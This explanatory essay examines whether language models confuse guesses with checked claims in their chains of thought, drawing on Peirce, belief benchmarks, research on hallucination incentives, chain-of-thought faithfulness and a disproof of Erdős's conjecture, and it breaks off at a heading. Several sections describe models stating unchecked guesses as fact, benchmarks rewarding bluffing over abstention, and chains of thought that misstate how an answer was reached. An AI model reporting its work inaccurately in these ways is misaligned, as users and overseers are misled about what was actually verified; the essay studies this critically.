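# How language models mix guessing with checking, and how weak steps spread through their reasoning

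## Guesses, checks and chains of reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to solve mathematics problems, find faults in software and explain experimental results, and the models often write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning mixes facts from the question, guesses, consequences of the guesses, calculations, and remarks that something has turned out right. Some researchers argue that the models don't keep these kinds of statement distinct, so that an untested guess early in the text can later become a premise and make the conclusion look better supported than it is.

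Judging that complaint requires some terms from computer science and some from the philosophy of science, where people have argued about guessing and checking since the nineteenth century.

### How a model writes out its reasoning

The unit of text is the token, a word or a fragment of a word. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it, and runs the model again on a text that is now one token longer. The probability of a whole text x₁, …, x_T is therefore a product:

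P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The probability of each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has just written. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. This procedure doesn't label any sentence as a guess, so a reader can recognize one only from words such as "probably" or from a lack of support.

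A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. It serves as scratch paper, so once the model has written "17 × 6 = 102", it can use the 102 in the next line. A step is any claim or calculation in the chain that later ones may use.

A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers usually do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right, for instance 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. An attempt with two errors that cancel out therefore scores the same as a correct derivation. But rechecking the arithmetic tends to produce more right answers, so training with an outcome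 reward can make checking more likely even though the program doesn't score the checks themselves.

### Peirce's three kinds of inference

Logicians before the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) commonly sorted arguments into necessary and probable ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, around 1865 he came to believe that probable arguments fall into two utterly different classes.

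Peirce gives his own illustration in *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, an essay of August 1878 that Project Gutenberg reproduces. He imagines entering a room that holds several bags of beans, with a handful of white beans on the table. After some searching, he finds that one bag contains only white beans. The example involves three statements, and any two can serve as premises for the third.

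| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Every bean in this bag is white. This handful came out of this bag. | This handful is white. |
| Induction | This handful came out of this bag. This handful is white. | Every bean in this bag is white. |
| Abduction | Every bean in this bag is white. This handful is white. | This handful came out of this bag. |

Only the deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. The induction goes from a sample to the whole bag and may be wrong about the beans at the bottom. The abduction, which Peirce called "hypothesis" in 1878, goes from a fact to a possible explanation, and it may be wrong because somebody could have brought the handful in from the kitchen. He described it as a "fair guess" and, as a rule, a weak kind of argument.

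Peirce later gave abduction a general form. If we observe a surprising fact C, and C would be a matter of course if A were true, then there is "reason to suspect that A is true". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that this cannot be how anyone gets a new idea, since A already appears in the second premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, Frankfurt also considered a reading on which abduction means adopting a hypothesis as worth investigating, without yet accepting it as true. He rejected that reading too, because endlessly many hypotheses might account for the same fact. Igor Douven, who wrote the entry, doubts this second objection because a hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it in any satisfying way, so there may be few real candidates. Whatever Peirce meant, understanding how language models mix guessing with checking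 requires the idea of a claim that deserves a test but has not yet had one.

In Peirce's mature work, the three inferences became phases of a single method. Abduction supplies a hypothesis. Deduction then derives an observable consequence that must hold if the hypothesis is true. For example, if the handful came from that bag, the bag should be open. In induction, which by then meant the whole process of testing, the investigator checks whether it is. If so, the investigator derives and tests further consequences, but if the bag is sewn shut, another hypothesis is needed.

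The 1878 essay also gives three rules for a fair test. The investigator should state the hypothesis as a question before making the observations that will test it, should not choose the kind of prediction for which the hypothesis is already known to work, and should record failures as honestly as successes.

Present-day writers often use "abduction" more broadly, for inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the facts better than its rivals do. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on abduction in language models, accordingly divides it into generating hypotheses and selecting among them. Selecting is more than guessing, but a person can still do it without checking anything, for example by ranking five explanations of the beans without looking in the bag.

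### Discovery and justification

Peirce's phases suggest an order in time, with guessing first and testing afterwards. In *Experience and Prediction*, the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach (1938) made a distinction that does not depend on order. He observed that actual thinking, including that of scientists, is vague and fluctuating and skips whole groups of operations that a complete argument would need. The theory of knowledge deals instead with a "rational reconstruction", in which the steps appear as they ought to in a consistent system. His example was the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how the same mathematician presents it to the public. He called the first the context of discovery and the second the context of justification.

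Later philosophers mostly use the terms for a simpler contrast. *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* (Aufrecht, 2018) quotes it as two questions about any claim p, "How did someone come to accept that p?" and "Is p justified?" A dream can explain how someone came to accept p, but it has no bearing on whether p is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* adds that most philosophers do not treat these as successive stages, and that some insert a third activity, pursuit, between having an idea and validating it. Pursuit is working an idea out to see where it leads, which doesn't require believing it.

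Aufrecht notes that Reichenbach allowed that a rational reconstruction may itself contain logical errors, and that he treated criticism of it as a separate task. This matters for machine-written reasoning because setting out an argument in good order doesn't show that it holds.

A chain of thought serves two purposes with different standards. The model uses it to search for an answer, so false starts and hunches are acceptable. Readers also treat it as the argument for the answer, and an unsupported hunch adds nothing to an argument.

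### Conjectures, established claims and four kinds of verification

A conjecture is a claim that someone puts forward as worth testing but that no check yet supports. An established claim has passed a check suited to its kind, such as a proof for a theorem or an experiment for a claim about a drug. A refuted claim has failed such a check. A claim's status is whether it is a conjecture, established or refuted at a given point in the reasoning.

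A claim's status, as a guess or as established, is separate from whether it is true. The mathematicians G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood worked for years to supply rigorous proofs for claims that Srinivasa Ramanujan had reached by intuition. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, uses this episode to show that the field did not accept intuition alone as grounds for trust. Even a true claim of Ramanujan's was a conjecture until it was proved. Status also differs from confidence. A mechanic may be nearly certain what is wrong with an engine before lifting the bonnet, but the diagnosis is still a guess until it is checked. An established claim can also lose that status if a later experiment overturns it.

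Verification is any process that establishes or refutes a conjecture. A procedure counts as verification only if it could reject the claim. For example, rereading a line and writing "this looks right" is a check only if rereading would sometimes have led to "this is wrong". Researchers use "verification" for at least four different activities, and much confusion about language models comes from mixing them up.

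One kind of check tests only the final answer. A program compares the model's number with the answer key or substitutes its solution back into the equation. This takes little compute and often settles whether the answer is right, but it doesn't test the reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method.

Checking a step means judging whether it follows from the earlier steps and the given facts. A person, a second language model, or a process reward model (a model trained to score each step of a solution) can do this. A step can pass this check and still be false if it relies on a false premise.

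Testing a hypothesis against the world combines Peirce's deduction and induction, first deriving a prediction that can be observed and then observing whether it holds. Rereading cannot replace this when the claim concerns a patient, a market or a server. A passed test supports the hypothesis under the conditions of the test, but a rival hypothesis could predict the same result.

Proving a statement formally means writing it and its proof in an artificial language, such as that of the proof checker Lean, so that a program can check every inference by mechanical rules. This catches almost all errors of inference. The proof establishes that the statement follows from the axioms and definitions in use. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended, and formal proof cannot supply a missing fact about the world.

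### The three-part charge

In April 2026, Gilda and Gilda argued in *Structured Abductive-Deductive-Inductive Reasoning for LLMs via Algebraic Invariants* that language models confuse generating a hypothesis with verifying it, cannot distinguish conjecture from validated knowledge, and let weak reasoning steps spread unchecked through a chain of inference.

Gilda and Gilda's argument borrows from Peirce. They write that in a single pass, a model produces hypotheses, checks them against constraints and gathers evidence, without marking which of these it is doing at any step. The result can read like a derivation even though some of its steps are guesses at a plausible explanation. They make a similar objection to a popular technique in which the model writes several chains of reasoning and takes the majority answer. Chains that share the same made-up claim will agree with one another, so their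 agreement is not evidence that the answer is correct.

This argument is based on how the models work, and Gilda and Gilda offer little direct evidence for it, so by the definitions above it is a conjecture. They cite the fall in models' accuracy as logic puzzles get larger, and a finding that chains of thought are often inaccurate accounts of what produced the answer. But a model could keep perfect track of its guesses and still fail a large puzzle by miscalculating. Most of their paper is about a remedy, an external program that records the status of each claim, and they describe their trials of it with a language model as preliminary.

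The claim also combines three conjectures of unequal strength. "Conflate" and "allow" describe what models do, and an experimenter can count how often they do it. "Cannot distinguish" asserts an inability. A model that reliably sorted its guesses from its established claims when asked would refute that part, even if it went on to build on the guesses. Mixing guesses with checks does harm when a conclusion rests on a guess that has been mistaken for an established claim, but the mixing is not a fault in itself, since by Reichenbach's account the private thinking of scientists is no tidier.

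### A software fault in five steps

Suppose that an online shop raises a price at 10:00, and at 10:20 a customer still sees the old one. The shop uses a cache, a store of ready-made copies that saves the server from doing the same work twice. An engineer asks a language model for a diagnosis, and the model writes this (invented) chain of thought:

1. The database has the new price, 12 euros, but the product page shows 10.
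2. Probably the cache: it may still hold the old page.
3. The cache keeps copies for an hour, and the price changed twenty minutes ago, so an old copy would still be there.
4. Since the cache is stale, the code that fetches the price is not at fault.
5. The fix is to clear the cache after every price change.

Step 1 is an observation. Step 2 is a good example of abduction, since a stale cache would explain the old price, and "probably" correctly marks this explanation as a conjecture. By step 4 the "probably" is gone, although nobody has checked the cache.

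The slide is easy to miss because step 3 looks like a check. It shows that the hypothesis fits facts already known, but Peirce's method requires a prediction that might fail, and step 3 makes none. Gilda and Gilda would count something close to step 3 as "deduction", because in their scheme that phase involves checking whether a hypothesis contradicts anything already validated. This test is weaker than Peirce's, and in this case a false hypothesis passes it.

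Suppose the cache holds only pictures, and the page takes its prices from a second copy of the database, which receives changes half an hour late. The timing described in step 3 is still correct. The engineer could have told the two explanations apart at 10:20 by clearing the cache, reloading the page and seeing whether the old price was still there. Instead, the engineer follows step 5 at 10:40, when the second copy has already caught up. The page shows 12 euros, so the fix appears to work, but the fault returns with the next price change. Checking the outcome didn't reveal that the diagnosis was wrong, and checking step 5 against step 4 wouldn't have either, because clearing a stale cache is a sensible thing to do.

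This chain shows all three parts of the charge. Step 3 takes the place of a test, step 4 states a conjecture as a fact, and step 5 builds on that mistake. A defender of the model could reply that engineers often say "since the cache is stale" as shorthand for "if we go on supposing that the cache is stale", which would count as pursuit in the philosophers' sense. The wording alone can't settle this, but how the model uses the claim is better evidence. Step 4 rules out the price-fetching code, which a supposition doesn't justify.

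## Why one stream of text mixes guesses with established claims

The stale-cache diagnosis is a single invented case, and a tired engineer could have written it too. The charge is about language models in general, so it needs a reason to expect the same slide wherever a model reasons at length. Critics give parts of that reason in different places. Assembled, they make this argument:

1. A single next-token process writes a model's conjectures, its inferences and its checks.
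2. Nothing in the text enforces a claim's status, and models handle the words that express status poorly.
3. A lucky guess earns the same outcome reward as a sound derivation, and most tests score a guess above "I don't know".
4. So a later step can use a conjecture as if it were established.

The last line says only that a later step *can* do this, which is much weaker than the inability that Gilda and Gilda allege.

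### One process for everything

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) base much of their argument in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* on how models produce text. They treat Reichenbach's two contexts as two jobs, generating hypotheses and testing them, and argue that a language model only generates them. They say it offers an explanation because similar explanations follow similar questions in its training text, and it has no outside feedback that would lead it to drop a bad one. In one of their examples of abduction, someone comes home to a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. That person can check whether the street is wet too, but a model can write "it rained, and the street is wet too" without anyone having looked. Floridi and colleagues grant that models choose well among listed explanations, often at a near-human level, and attribute this to patterns of human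 explanation in the training text.

One process writes all of a language model's text, but this implies less than critics suggest. The probability of any text, whatever its source, is the product of each word's probability given the words before it. If someone collected all the notebooks that a careful chemist might write, each word in them would also have such a probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the "autocomplete" view of language models, arguing that it is statistically no more significant than the fact that human speakers produce one word at a time. This product formula describes the order in which words come out but doesn't specify the computation that selects them.

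They also give a small example where the stream itself makes a check possible. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out, checked whether each letter was a D, and correctly answered 1. Both models choose one token at a time, but a model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", so the separate letters aren't available to it until it writes them down. The tally could have differed from a first guess, which makes it a real check by the definition given earlier.

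Floridi and colleagues' argument holds only where checking requires contact with the world. They say that models don't validate their candidates against reality unless other systems assist them, and that this exception only proves their point. They are right about the online shop, because writing more text could not have settled whether the second copy of the database was running late. But an engineer without access to the servers couldn't have settled it either, and we wouldn't say that this engineer confuses guessing with checking. Counting letters and proving theorems don't require such access.

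### Words for belief, knowledge and fact

English grammar doesn't stop a writer from treating a guess as an established claim. A writer can put "probably the cache" and, two lines later, "since the cache is stale", without checking anything in between, and both are grammatical. In many programming languages, by contrast, a program that tries to multiply a name by a number won't run, because the language tracks the type of each item. People's writing can mix guesses with established claims too, so the argument about models depends on whether they handle words such as "believe", "know" and "probably" worse than a competent writer does.

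The best-known evidence comes from *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a benchmark called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation). KaBLE has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, built on statements that are clearly true or clearly false. In some tasks, the model must judge whether a statement is true. In others, the question has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", and the right answer is yes whether or not X is true. A third-person version attributes the belief to someone else, such as Mary. When X was false, the 15 models in this first study correctly answered yes 54.4% of the time in the first person and 80.7% in the third.

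A larger study of 24 models appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. The figures below come from the publisher's summary, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Nature Asia, 2025). "Newer" means GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and models released after it.

| Measure | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
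| Accuracy in judging false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Drop in acknowledging "I believe that X" when X is false | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Drop in acknowledging "Mary believes that X" when X is false | 1.6% | 15.5% |

James Zou, who led the work, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. The model explains that the 10% figure is a myth instead of answering "10%". According to Zou, models designed for reasoning still showed such inconsistencies.

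The newer models attribute a false belief to Mary almost as readily as a true one, so it is hard to conclude from the table that they lack the idea of a false belief. Something about the first-person question leads them to make mistakes. To find out what, Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions in KaBLE's first-person task, which has 500 true and 500 false statements. Ten models with public weights answered all 18 versions.

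The size and direction of the gap depended on the wording. With "I believe", the models confirmed true beliefs 28 percentage points more often than false ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt" it reversed, and the models confirmed doubts about false statements 14 points more often than doubts about true ones. This reversal suggests that the models were answering whether the user was right, since someone who doubts a false statement is right to doubt it.

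The chains of thought support the same conclusion. A second language model sorted a sample of them by type of reasoning, and in 42.9% the model being tested had mainly checked whether the statement was true. On false statements, those chains led to the correct answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Since the wording of a question could affect both the checking and the answer, Nguyen and Salim then varied the instructions. Across the wordings "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false statements was 48.3% with no special instruction, 37.2% when the models were told to fact-check, and 80.7% when they were told not to. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can do the task but mistake it for a different one.

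The correct answer is always yes, so anything that makes a model more agreeable raises its score. Nguyen and Salim shuffled the options, which ruled out a simple preference for the first one, but they left questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?" for later work. They also tested no closed frontier models. Even so, adding one sentence changed accuracy by more than 30 points, which is hard to explain if the models simply lack the ability.

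These experiments are weaker evidence than they first appear for the charge that models mix their own guesses with established claims. They test a user's belief stated one sentence earlier, whereas a model's own guess may be hundreds of lines back. The errors also run in opposite directions. The KaBLE models check a claim when asked only to report who holds it, while the model in the cache example treated a claim it held as though it had checked it. In both cases, a model fails to keep "someone holds that X" apart from "X is true". Neither study directly tested whether a hedge is preserved. An experimenter could do that by putting "probably" in an early step and seeing whether the word, or an equivalent caution, is still there when a later step, a summary or a second model uses the claim.

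### Why guessing scores well

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or worked at OpenAI, give the fullest account of why models state guesses with confidence. They discuss the first stage of training separately from everything after it.

In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a body of text. Suppose that the text contains no errors at all. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model will still produce some, by comparing writing with an apparently easier job, sorting valid statements from errors. Imagine a half-and-half mixture of the two, and call a statement valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Then

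err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the chance that the model writes an error, err_sort is the share of the mixture that it sorts wrongly, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid statements and errors. The term δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the data, and they argue that it is small after this stage. Birthdays illustrate the bound. They follow no pattern, so a model can't sort true ones from false ones if it hasn't seen them, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes |V| / |E| small. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, and it writes the wrong dates in the same form as the right ones.

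Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. For example, two models might take a 100-question test on which both know 60 of the answers. For each of the other 40 questions, both have narrowed the answer down to four equally likely options. One model guesses every time and should get about 10 right, while the other says "I don't know" to all 40.

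| Scoring | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer, 0 for anything else | 70 | 60 |
| The same, but −1 for a wrong answer | 40 | 60 |
| The same, but −3 for a wrong answer | −20 | 60 |

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use the scoring in the top row, which grades answers as right or wrong and gives nothing for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its grading guide an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains a made-up claim. Under right-or-wrong scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, because even an unlikely guess might earn a point.

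Their remedy is to print a confidence target t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The lower two rows of the table correspond to t = 0.5 and t = 0.75. (For 0.75 Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

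This explains overconfident answers well, but confused steps less well. A grader that scores only the answer doesn't penalize a "probably" in the middle of the chain, so the model gains nothing by dropping it. Rewarding bluffs also needn't make a model mistake its guesses for facts, since students who bluff in an exam usually know they are bluffing.

As with rechecked arithmetic, an outcome reward can favour checking. Suppose a problem has two possible explanations. Committing to the likelier one gives the right answer 70% of the time, and testing it first gives the right answer 95% of the time, so training should favour the test. When no test is available, or the chain has to be short, committing is the best the model can do, and training strengthens the successful 70% of those chains, including their unmarked guesses. An outcome reward therefore doesn't teach a model to confuse guesses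 with established claims, but it corrects that confusion only when the answer is wrong.

### Failing to mark, to represent or to check

The text alone doesn't determine whether a later step uses a conjecture as if it were established. The criticism that models mix guesses with established claims covers three failings that can occur separately.

A model fails to mark a claim's status when its text gives no sign that the claim is a guess. It fails to represent the status when nothing in its internal computation differs between a guess and an established claim. It is unable to check the claim when it has no procedure that could reject it. These failures can occur separately. A mechanic who writes "replace fuel pump" on a job sheet, but thinks there is only an even chance that the pump is at fault, has represented the status without marking it. A model that often writes "probably" because engineers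 do has marked a status that it may not represent. In the online shop example, a model might mark and represent the status properly but still be unable to check the claim, because it can't clear the cache.

A model's text is direct evidence only of whether the model marks its guesses, not of whether it represents uncertainty internally. Kalai and colleagues point to earlier work in which models' internal activity, and their replies to questions about their own answers, contained signals that predicted accuracy and uncertainty. A model can therefore have information about how uncertain a claim is without writing it down. Researchers have begun to probe whether similar signals distinguish valid from invalid reasoning, which is a harder question.

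A model that backtracks from an earlier claim cannot have been treating it as permanently settled. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments where stronger models continued weaker models' partial reasoning. When that reasoning was wrong, the stronger models often backtracked successfully, but when they had to answer immediately, they often kept the weaker model's wrong answer. At least in these experiments, whether a model treated a claim as established seems to have depended partly on how much opportunity it had to reconsider.

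When a language model backtracks by writing "wait, that's wrong," the mistaken line stays in the text, and the probability of every later token still depends on it. The correction is just more text, so the model has to give it more weight than the mistake each time the subject comes up.

Like people thinking aloud, a model can leave its guesses unmarked, and this alone doesn't show that it can't tell a guess from a result. But scientists separate what they tested from what they suspected before they publish, while readers often receive a model's answer without anyone having done so.

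### Whether the written steps are the reasoning

Looking for hedges in a chain of thought is worthwhile only if the chain is related to how the model reaches its answer. Researchers disagree sharply about whether it is, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes both positions.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts that reasoning models are more accurate than earlier ones. But she says that the text they write doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, and that much of it can be removed without harm. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University goes further and calls the text "mumblings". His working hypothesis is that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning. On this view, the intermediate text helps the model in the way that muttering related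 words can jog a person's memory, and the meaning of the words matters little.

Several experiments support this view. In 2025 Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task didn't get worse. A model trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. A team from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the thinking steps in leading open models barely affected their answers to mathematics questions.

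Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, dismisses such work. He told Quanta that Apple's results, which showed reasoning models collapsing on harder puzzles, came from a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't share. He thinks the model reasons in its chain of thought as a human would. The researchers Quanta interviewed on both sides accepted that failures of small open models may not occur in the newest products.

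The experiments with dots and swapped traces establish that text can help without meaning anything, but not that its meaning never helps. If 30% to 60% of steps have minimal effect, then 40% to 70% have more than that. The work on partial traces found that the gains from a longer trace came mainly from relevant content rather than from length or a general style of reasoning. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question on competition mathematics. It defines the "potential" of a partial chain as, roughly, the chance that a model will reach the right answer if it continues from there. Rather than climbing steadily, this potential can stay flat for a long time, jump at a single insight, and fall when the model follows a promising idea into a dead end. Such a fall suggests that the content matters, because a plausible wrong idea should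 do little harm if the words are only a warm-up.

Findings are mixed on whether the text accurately explains the answer, which is a separate question from whether it influences the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents misleading chains of thought on ordinary questions that nobody had rigged, but describes them as rare. It recommends using chains of thought to flag unreliable answers and advises against using them to certify good ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though the study tested only one kind of planted hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to flatter the user. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes chains that contain no false reasons but leave out an important part of the decision.

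This dispute weakens the charge as well as the defence. Gilda and Gilda cite the unfaithfulness of chains of thought to support their case, but the less a chain reflects the model's actual computation, the less anyone can infer from its missing labels. A model might represent its uncertainty well and still write step 4 without "probably". It might also write "let me verify this" without verifying anything. Even if Kambhampati is right, the complaint about readers stands, because an engineer who takes the chain as an argument for clearing the cache will be misled however the model arrived at it.

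### The unit distance proof

When Quanta asked whether OpenAI had used outside tools for its best-known mathematical result of that spring, Bubeck pointed to the model's chain of thought. The result concerns a question the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane.

Placing n points one unit apart in a row gives n − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found more by shrinking a larger-spaced grid. Because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside a large grid of whole-number positions has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into 1, which gives roughly 8n pairs. Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs, up to about n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The term C/log log n approaches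 zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the extra term in the exponent must approach zero for any arrangement of points, and most experts believed him.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. For infinitely many n, the model's proof constructs n points with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances, for some fixed δ > 0. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős had worked in one number system and used more and more primes, while the new proof uses a fixed set of primes and an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems. According to OpenAI, the model was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics and no surrounding software to search through proof strategies.

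Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Thomas Bloom, discuss the result in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. They report that the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, another OpenAI system. Bloom calls the original proof completely valid. A separate project, *Beyond the Library* (2026), has since translated the argument into 14,831 lines of Lean. The translation takes two earlier published theorems as given, and the project's researchers checked the statements of both against the sources by hand.

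Arul Shankar, another of the nine, describes the model running quickly through a vast range of ideas in its chain of thought, most of them attempts to build a counterexample. The decisive passage begins "Suppose optimistically that", after which the model worked towards the proof quite methodically. In an earlier line starting with "Maybe", the model suggested that an apparent annoyance could be a source of counterexamples, and ended with "Number fields deserve a closer look." This is pursuit in the philosophers' sense. The model explored a conjecture that it had labelled as one, and its final argument didn't depend on the optimistic assumption.

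Language models can keep conjectures apart from established claims, and they don't always let weak steps through. Otherwise, OpenAI's model would have been extremely unlikely to produce a correct proof this difficult in a single stream of text. The model wrote the proof without an external record of each claim's status, of the kind that Gilda and Gilda recommend, though such records may well help. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many agents, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, that carried partial results, objections and failed attempts through 15 rounds of work and arrived at the same central construction.

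The case is less informative about how the model kept track of its guesses. OpenAI hasn't published the raw chain of thought. According to Quanta, the public version is a rewritten summary that two human experts produced with Codex. "Suppose optimistically that" may be the model's own wording, but nobody outside the company can tell how many hedges the rewriting removed. Timothy Gowers, also among the nine, raises the possibility that much more thought lies behind each step in the chain. Because a proof can be checked on paper, the result doesn't bear on Floridi and colleagues' point about claims that only an observation can settle.

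One success also doesn't show how often a model succeeds. OpenAI had tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for the company, notes that the best mathematics AI has done autonomously has come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. His co-author Melanie Matchett Wood reminds readers that this result leaves out all the times an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects it will often be easier for an AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one, and she doesn't think mathematicians are ready for that.

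## Testing a hypothesis instead of confirming it

When only an observation can settle a claim, someone has to choose what to observe. If they choose poorly, the claim remains a conjecture even when the result matches the prediction, because the same result might have occurred if the claim were false.

### Severe tests

In the definition that *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) attributes to the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo, a hypothesis passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and, with high probability, would have failed the test had it been false. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) quotes her related principle that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method was "practically incapable of finding flaws" in the claim.

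Step 3 of the online shop diagnosis does not meet this standard, because a false diagnosis was certain to pass it. Clearing the cache at 10:20 would have been a severe test.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose the diagnosis starts with an even chance of being right, a true diagnosis always passes the test, and a false one passes with probability f. After a pass, the probability that the diagnosis is right is

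1 / (1 + f)

With f = 1, as in step 3, it stays at 50%. It rises to 53% with f = 0.9 and to 95% with f = 0.05. Mayo rejects the Bayesian approach to testing and works with the error rates of methods instead, but the two approaches give the same advice on this point.

### The 2-4-6 task

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that these fitted a hidden rule. To find the rule, they proposed other triples and learned whether each one fitted. A game might go like this:

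| Turn | Current guess | Triple proposed | Fits the guess? | Fits the hidden rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even numbers rising by two | 8, 10, 12 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Even numbers rising by two | 20, 22, 24 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Even numbers rising by two | 1, 3, 5 | No | Yes |
| 4 | Any numbers rising by two | 1, 2, 10 | No | Yes |
| 5 | Any increasing numbers | 3, 2, 1 | No | No |

The hidden rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Turns 1 and 2 could not have refuted the first guess, even though they feel like progress, because even numbers rising by two are always increasing. Turn 3 refuted it. The final guess could have failed the test at turn 5, because 3, 2, 1 would have fitted if the rule had been, for example, "any three different numbers".

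Six of Wason's 29 participants named the rule at their first attempt, and 21 found it eventually. Wason compared how many of a person's tests contradicted their current guess (incompatible) with how many fitted it (compatible). *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests averaged 1.79 among the people who were right first time and 0.24 among the others. Psychologists took the result as a classic example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes.

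In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out that a compatible test can also refute a guess. If the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and someone guesses "any increasing numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess, gets a "no" and refutes it. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, set out all the ways in which a guess can be wrong:

| The guess is | A triple that fits the guess | A triple that doesn't fit the guess |
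|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Always gets "yes", so it can't refute | Refutes if it gets "yes" |
| Too broad | Refutes if it gets "no" | Always gets "no", so it can't refute |
| Partly overlapping with the rule | Refutes if it gets "no" | Refutes if it gets "yes" |
| Entirely separate from the rule | Always gets "no", so it refutes | Refutes if it gets "yes" |

Whether a test is severe therefore depends on how the guess is wrong, which the player doesn't know. *Error and Inference* (2011), a critical review of Mayo's approach, makes a related objection to her definition, that the chance of failing "if false" depends on how one models the world in which the hypothesis is false. In practice, a player can try triples of both kinds. Incompatible tests help in Wason's task because 2, 4, 6 suggests a rule that is too narrow, so a low ratio is a handicap there but not necessarily in other investigations.

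### Language models playing the game

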